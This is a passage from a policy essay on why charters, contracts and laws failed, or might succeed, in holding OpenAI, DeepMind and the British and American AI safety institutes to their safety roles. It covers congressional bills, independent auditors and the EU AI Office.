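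Unlike a company's charter, a law also binds its rivals, so a careful company loses less ground to them by complying. Laws can also still apply when staff change employers. If OpenAI's employees had moved to Microsoft under today's rules, they would have joined another company that the rules cover. A new start-up would escape some of the American duties at first, because these apply in full only above $500 million in annual revenue. Companies can also lobby to weaken laws. For example, the federal bill that Anthropic drafted in 2026 would have weakened parts of state law.

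### Would better drafting have held them?

One well-supported explanation for these failures is that the founders wrote poor terms. OpenAI's pledge of computing power to the Superalignment team had no schedule, its merge-and-assist clause had no outside judge, and its profit cap could be negotiated by the people it was meant to restrain. DeepMind's ethics agreement was secret. If the terms had been published, with clear dates and a named enforcer, supporters would at least have known sooner when a company was leaving its role.

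OpenAI's directors had a clear legal right to dismiss Altman in 2023. They used it, but had to take him back because the staff could leave and Microsoft could hire them. A guard written into a company's constitution gives control over its name, bank accounts and board, but it can't make several hundred engineers stay. In AI, engineers, chips and future investment are most of what makes a company worth controlling.

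The weakness may have been in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft rather than in its charter. If the contract had ended Microsoft's licence in the event that it hired large numbers of OpenAI's staff, their threat to leave would have been much weaker, though competition law limits agreements between companies not to recruit from each other. But OpenAI needed Microsoft's money and chips when it signed, and DeepMind was in the same position with Google. Founders most need guards when they depend on a powerful partner, but that dependence lets the partner refuse clauses that would hurt it.

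The attorneys general succeeded because OpenAI could not turn a Delaware charity into a different kind of company without their agreement or a fight in court, and its investors were waiting. SoftBank, the largest of them, could reportedly have cut its investment by $10 billion if OpenAI had not finished restructuring by the end of 2025. For those months the two officials were an obligatory passage point, Callon's term for the researchers' position at St Brieuc. In the inequality on staying and leaving, they had raised what the company would lose by going ahead without them. California seems to have considered that OpenAI might leave, since the company must give notice before moving its headquarters out of the state.

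Of all the guards designed for these companies, this one most clearly changed a major decision and made the change last. The result was still a compromise, in which the non-profit kept control and investors got rid of the cap. When OpenAI's board changed a decision, the change lasted five days. SB 53 requires companies to publish and report information they might have kept private, but there is no public case of it stopping a model. When a government took leading models off the market in June 2026, it used export controls, which nobody had written with the safety agenda in mind.

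## Guards on government institutes

California and Delaware could bargain with OpenAI because it needed their agreement to restructure. No outsider had similar power over the British and American institutes. Peter Kyle changed the British one with a press release and a letter. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, likewise announced the American change under President Trump's direction (NIST, 2025).

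### Why an announcement was enough

Both governments created their institutes by executive decision, so later officials could alter them the same way. No Act of Parliament set out the British institute's duties, and Andy Burnham could move it to the Cabinet Office without a vote. The US institute began with an executive order, as American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* recounts. It sits inside NIST, which has a basis in law and a Senate-confirmed director. But Congress never told NIST to keep an AI safety institute, so Lutnick could rewrite the institute's tasks without changing the laws that govern NIST.

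The advantage of this approach was speed. Sunak's government set up its institute a week after he announced it, whereas a bill would probably have taken most of a year. Voluntary access to models was also quick to arrange, but it left the institutes dependent on the goodwill of developers as well as ministers. In Callon's terms, the agenda's supporters had enrolled two governments but had almost no devices of interessement to hold them to their roles.

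### Tasks fixed in law

If an Act of Parliament had listed testing for bias among the institute's duties, Kyle would have had to ask Parliament to remove it. He would probably have won, because Labour had a very large majority, but he would have had to defend the change before making it. Instead, he explained it to a parliamentary committee ten days afterwards. In America, a similar law could have stopped Lutnick from dropping the science of AI safety from the institute's tasks, and the duties would have remained in force after Biden's executive order ended. Neither law would have stopped a government from putting misuse first and giving the other duties few staff and a small budget.

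Members of Congress have tried several times to pass such a law. Committees in both chambers approved bills in 2024, while the institute still had its original name, but neither bill got a vote of the full chamber. MeriTalk reports that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, then set out to make the institute's work permanent. He and four colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) on 18 June 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later. The bill then seems to have stalled. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that, by mid-September, none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor. Bills that have not passed by 3 January 2027, when the present Congress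 ends, will lapse.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), a replacement text for Obernolte's bill dated 22 June, would turn the institute into the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The center would measure risks to national and economic security, including cyber-attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The text does not mention loss of control, though it lets the director examine any system he or she thinks relevant. The law would therefore make permanent something close to the narrower job that Lutnick set in 2025. Because a law of this kind protects the terms in force when legislators write it, supporters of the safety agenda would have got better terms in 2024.

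A separate proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, is closer to their main concern. It would direct the institute to track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors without human help, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. If it passed, a later commerce secretary could not remove that subject by publishing a new list.

### Directors and money

A fixed term of office might have kept Collin Burns in the director's job, which he lost after four days, but it could not have kept Chris Fall, who resigned in July 2026 after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). It would have made no difference to the work on bias in Britain, because Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, kept his post and defended the new focus. The House committee's text lets the commerce secretary appoint the director and sets no term.

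American courts have also made such protection less dependable. In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed removal only for misconduct or neglect. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) lists the Supreme Court's decision in her case among rulings that have newly constrained agencies' independence, and predicts that neutral technical oversight by such agencies will suffer. Congress has traditionally had more freedom to protect officials who rank below the heads of agencies, and the director of a testing centre with no power to regulate ranks far below a trade commissioner. Some protection might therefore survive a legal challenge, but it can't be relied on.

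Money is easier to secure, though neither government used the budget to redirect its institute. NIST prepared to dismiss recent hires in February 2025 as part of a campaign to shrink the federal workforce, and the institute's staff would still have been at risk with five years of funding guaranteed. Secure funding mainly protects against gradual underfunding. Obernolte's bill would authorise $20 million a year until 2032, twice the present sum, but Congress would still have to approve the money each year. Roll Call reports that Obernolte called the sum insufficient and proposed $100 million in an amendment, which he withdrew because nobody yet knew the right figure. The committee's text would also end the institute's legal basis five years after the bill became law.

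### A duty to publish

A legal duty to publish is the only guard that directly addresses the White House's June 2026 instruction to stop releasing reviews of models, and Obernolte's bill would not create one. Under the committee's text, the director "may" publish an evaluation but may not release information supplied by a company without its consent. The bill would give a director who wanted to publish a slightly stronger legal basis than today, but the director could still lawfully obey an order not to publish.

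A real duty to publish is hard to draft because it needs an exception for details that would help an attacker, and officials who prefer silence will stretch that exception. Congress could limit this by requiring the institute to publish a summary of every test within a fixed time, or to explain in writing to congressional committees why it withheld one. These rules would not have helped with the British decision to stop testing for bias, because there would have been no new results to publish.

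Another approach is to give the information to more people. In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of a much broader law, the Great American AI Act. It reuses a longstanding bipartisan bill to write the institute into law, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) said that state attorneys general could choose to receive the confidential information that developers disclose and could help enforce the law, so that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure". The White House does not appoint these officials, so they could still act if it lost interest. But the draft would also have weakened the states by overriding many of their AI laws for three years, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

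### Powers to obtain models

Both institutes test models because developers let them. The House committee's text would keep the American agreements voluntary and give the director no power to regulate. No leading American developer is known to have refused the US institute a model since signing, so a legal power to demand models would have changed little there so far. Such a power would matter if a company ever had something to hide, but it would not have stopped the White House from keeping the results secret.

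The British institute lost access for 17 days in September 2026, at the White House's request. A British law could have made testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. But Britain is a small market compared with America, so a company facing conflicting demands from the two governments might have launched later in Britain. The law would have given ministers leverage, but perhaps not access to the model.

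Three stronger bills were before Congress by 4 December 2026, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would test | Main power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies, before internal or public use | Binding safety standards, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |
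| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | No release of an advanced model without approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest towards what the safety agenda's supporters once hoped governments would do. It would let the US institute require companies to keep people meaningfully involved in AI research, which would in effect ban fully automating it. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. The act has one Republican backer. Democrats will control Congress from January, but Trump could still veto a bill. IAPP's *A view from DC* also reports that in spring 2026 the White House asked Congress not to create any new federal body to write AI rules.

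Government institutes also need reliable tests to use their powers well. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objected that the main requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework depend on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. An official who can demand a model but can't reliably measure its danger must either approve it on trust or block it on suspicion.

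### Testers outside government

One guard against ministers redirecting an institute is to spread the testing among organisations they do not run. Obernolte and Trahan introduced a bill that would require large developers to hire a licensed verification organisation, give it enough access to check their safety plans and let it report to the US institute, according to Cybersecurity Dive. But an auditor that depends on a developer for its fees has a reason to be lenient. The Federation of American Scientists therefore proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, pay them from industry fees and assign them to companies, so that no developer could pick its own. The fees would be optional, which is a weakness because a developer whose model would do badly in an audit is the most likely to opt out.

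This would have partly filled the silence of June 2026, because auditors could have kept reporting when the institute could not. But it would take time. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the private audit market in the original FRONTIER Act would take years to set up, while the bill would have overridden state laws immediately. In September 2026 the same group and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked the Senate for mandatory, independent audits. They wrote that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's task force on AI has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. That is faster than any bill, but it is another decision a president can reverse by announcement.

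### Britain's missing bill and Europe's law

British ministers promised to legislate but did not. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for new laws, the government mentioned requirements on the developers of the most powerful models. That November, Kyle said a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. Three months later he changed the institute's name and remit himself, and he left the department in September 2025 without having introduced the bill. An arm's-length institute might have resisted him over bias. The promise is therefore one that the agenda's supporters could reasonably have relied on, although it concerned future law rather than the institute's work.

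The European Union's AI Office is the nearest example of the alternative. It also began with an executive decision, by the European Commission in January 2024, and its staff are Commission officials. But the EU AI Act then gave the Commission duties and powers that the office exercises. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from developers, evaluate their models, inspect source code where necessary and appoint independent experts. A panel of outside scientists can alert it to a dangerous model. The Act's preamble mentions models that copy themselves and problems in controlling AI. The code of practice that guides compliance also lists loss of control as one of four risks that developers of the most powerful models must assess, so a commissioner could not drop the subject just by writing a letter.

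The office is less independent than this suggests. Commissioners still decide whether to open an investigation, and Washington and European industry can pressure them. The law can also be rolled back. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying other parts of the Act before they had taken effect, though it needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments, a far higher bar than Kyle or Lutnick faced. The office's legal powers also took time to establish. By the date its enforcement powers began, the British institute had been testing models for more than two and a half years.

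No law held the international network of institutes together. Ten countries and the EU agreed to co-operate on AI safety at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, six months before the San Francisco meeting. In December 2025 their International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as co-ordinator. Several members, including Japan and Canada, still had "safety" in their own institutes' names, so the network followed its two most powerful members rather than its majority. The new name describes a method but not its purpose. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a similar turn at international meetings, away from safety and towards sovereignty, investment and adoption. The change probably mattered less for the network's technical work, since members had already been running joint tests of models under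 the old name and had always found measurement the easiest part to share.

### The case for letting governments change course

Laws may protect an institute less than their supporters hope. Congress established the foreign aid agency USAID in law in 1998, and the Trump administration dismantled it within months in 2025. A government that follows the letter of a statute can still leave posts empty or appoint a director who does not believe in the job.

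Guards that work too well are also open to a democratic objection. Trump told voters he would cancel Biden's order, and they elected him. A small group of donors and researchers had pressed governments to take AI risk seriously, and it would be strange if their success in 2023 bound every later government. Ministers have to weigh the risk of losing control of AI against fraud, hospitals and defence, and unlike safety researchers, they answer for the result at elections.

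The argument from democracy is a good defence of Lutnick's new task list and a fair one of Kyle's decision on bias, which no manifesto had mentioned but which he at least announced and explained. It does not justify the instruction to stop publishing, because voters cannot judge a government's priorities on AI if it conceals what its own testers have found. It is therefore a stronger argument against laws that fix an institute's tasks than against laws that require it to report.

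Flexibility may even have helped the British institute survive. Ministers who wanted a security agency could have one without closing anything, and researchers could turn to monitoring AI agents as that problem grew, without waiting for Parliament to amend a list drawn up in 2023. An institute with "safety" fixed in its statute would have been a more conspicuous target in the week of the Paris summit. But this is a guess about what Kyle would have done, and nothing he wrote suggests that he considered closing the institute. The US institute was just as flexible. It also survived a change of government by taking a new name, but the same flexibility let officials silence it a year later. Since neither institute had a statute, the lack of one cannot explain why they fared so differently, and the people in charge explain more of the difference.
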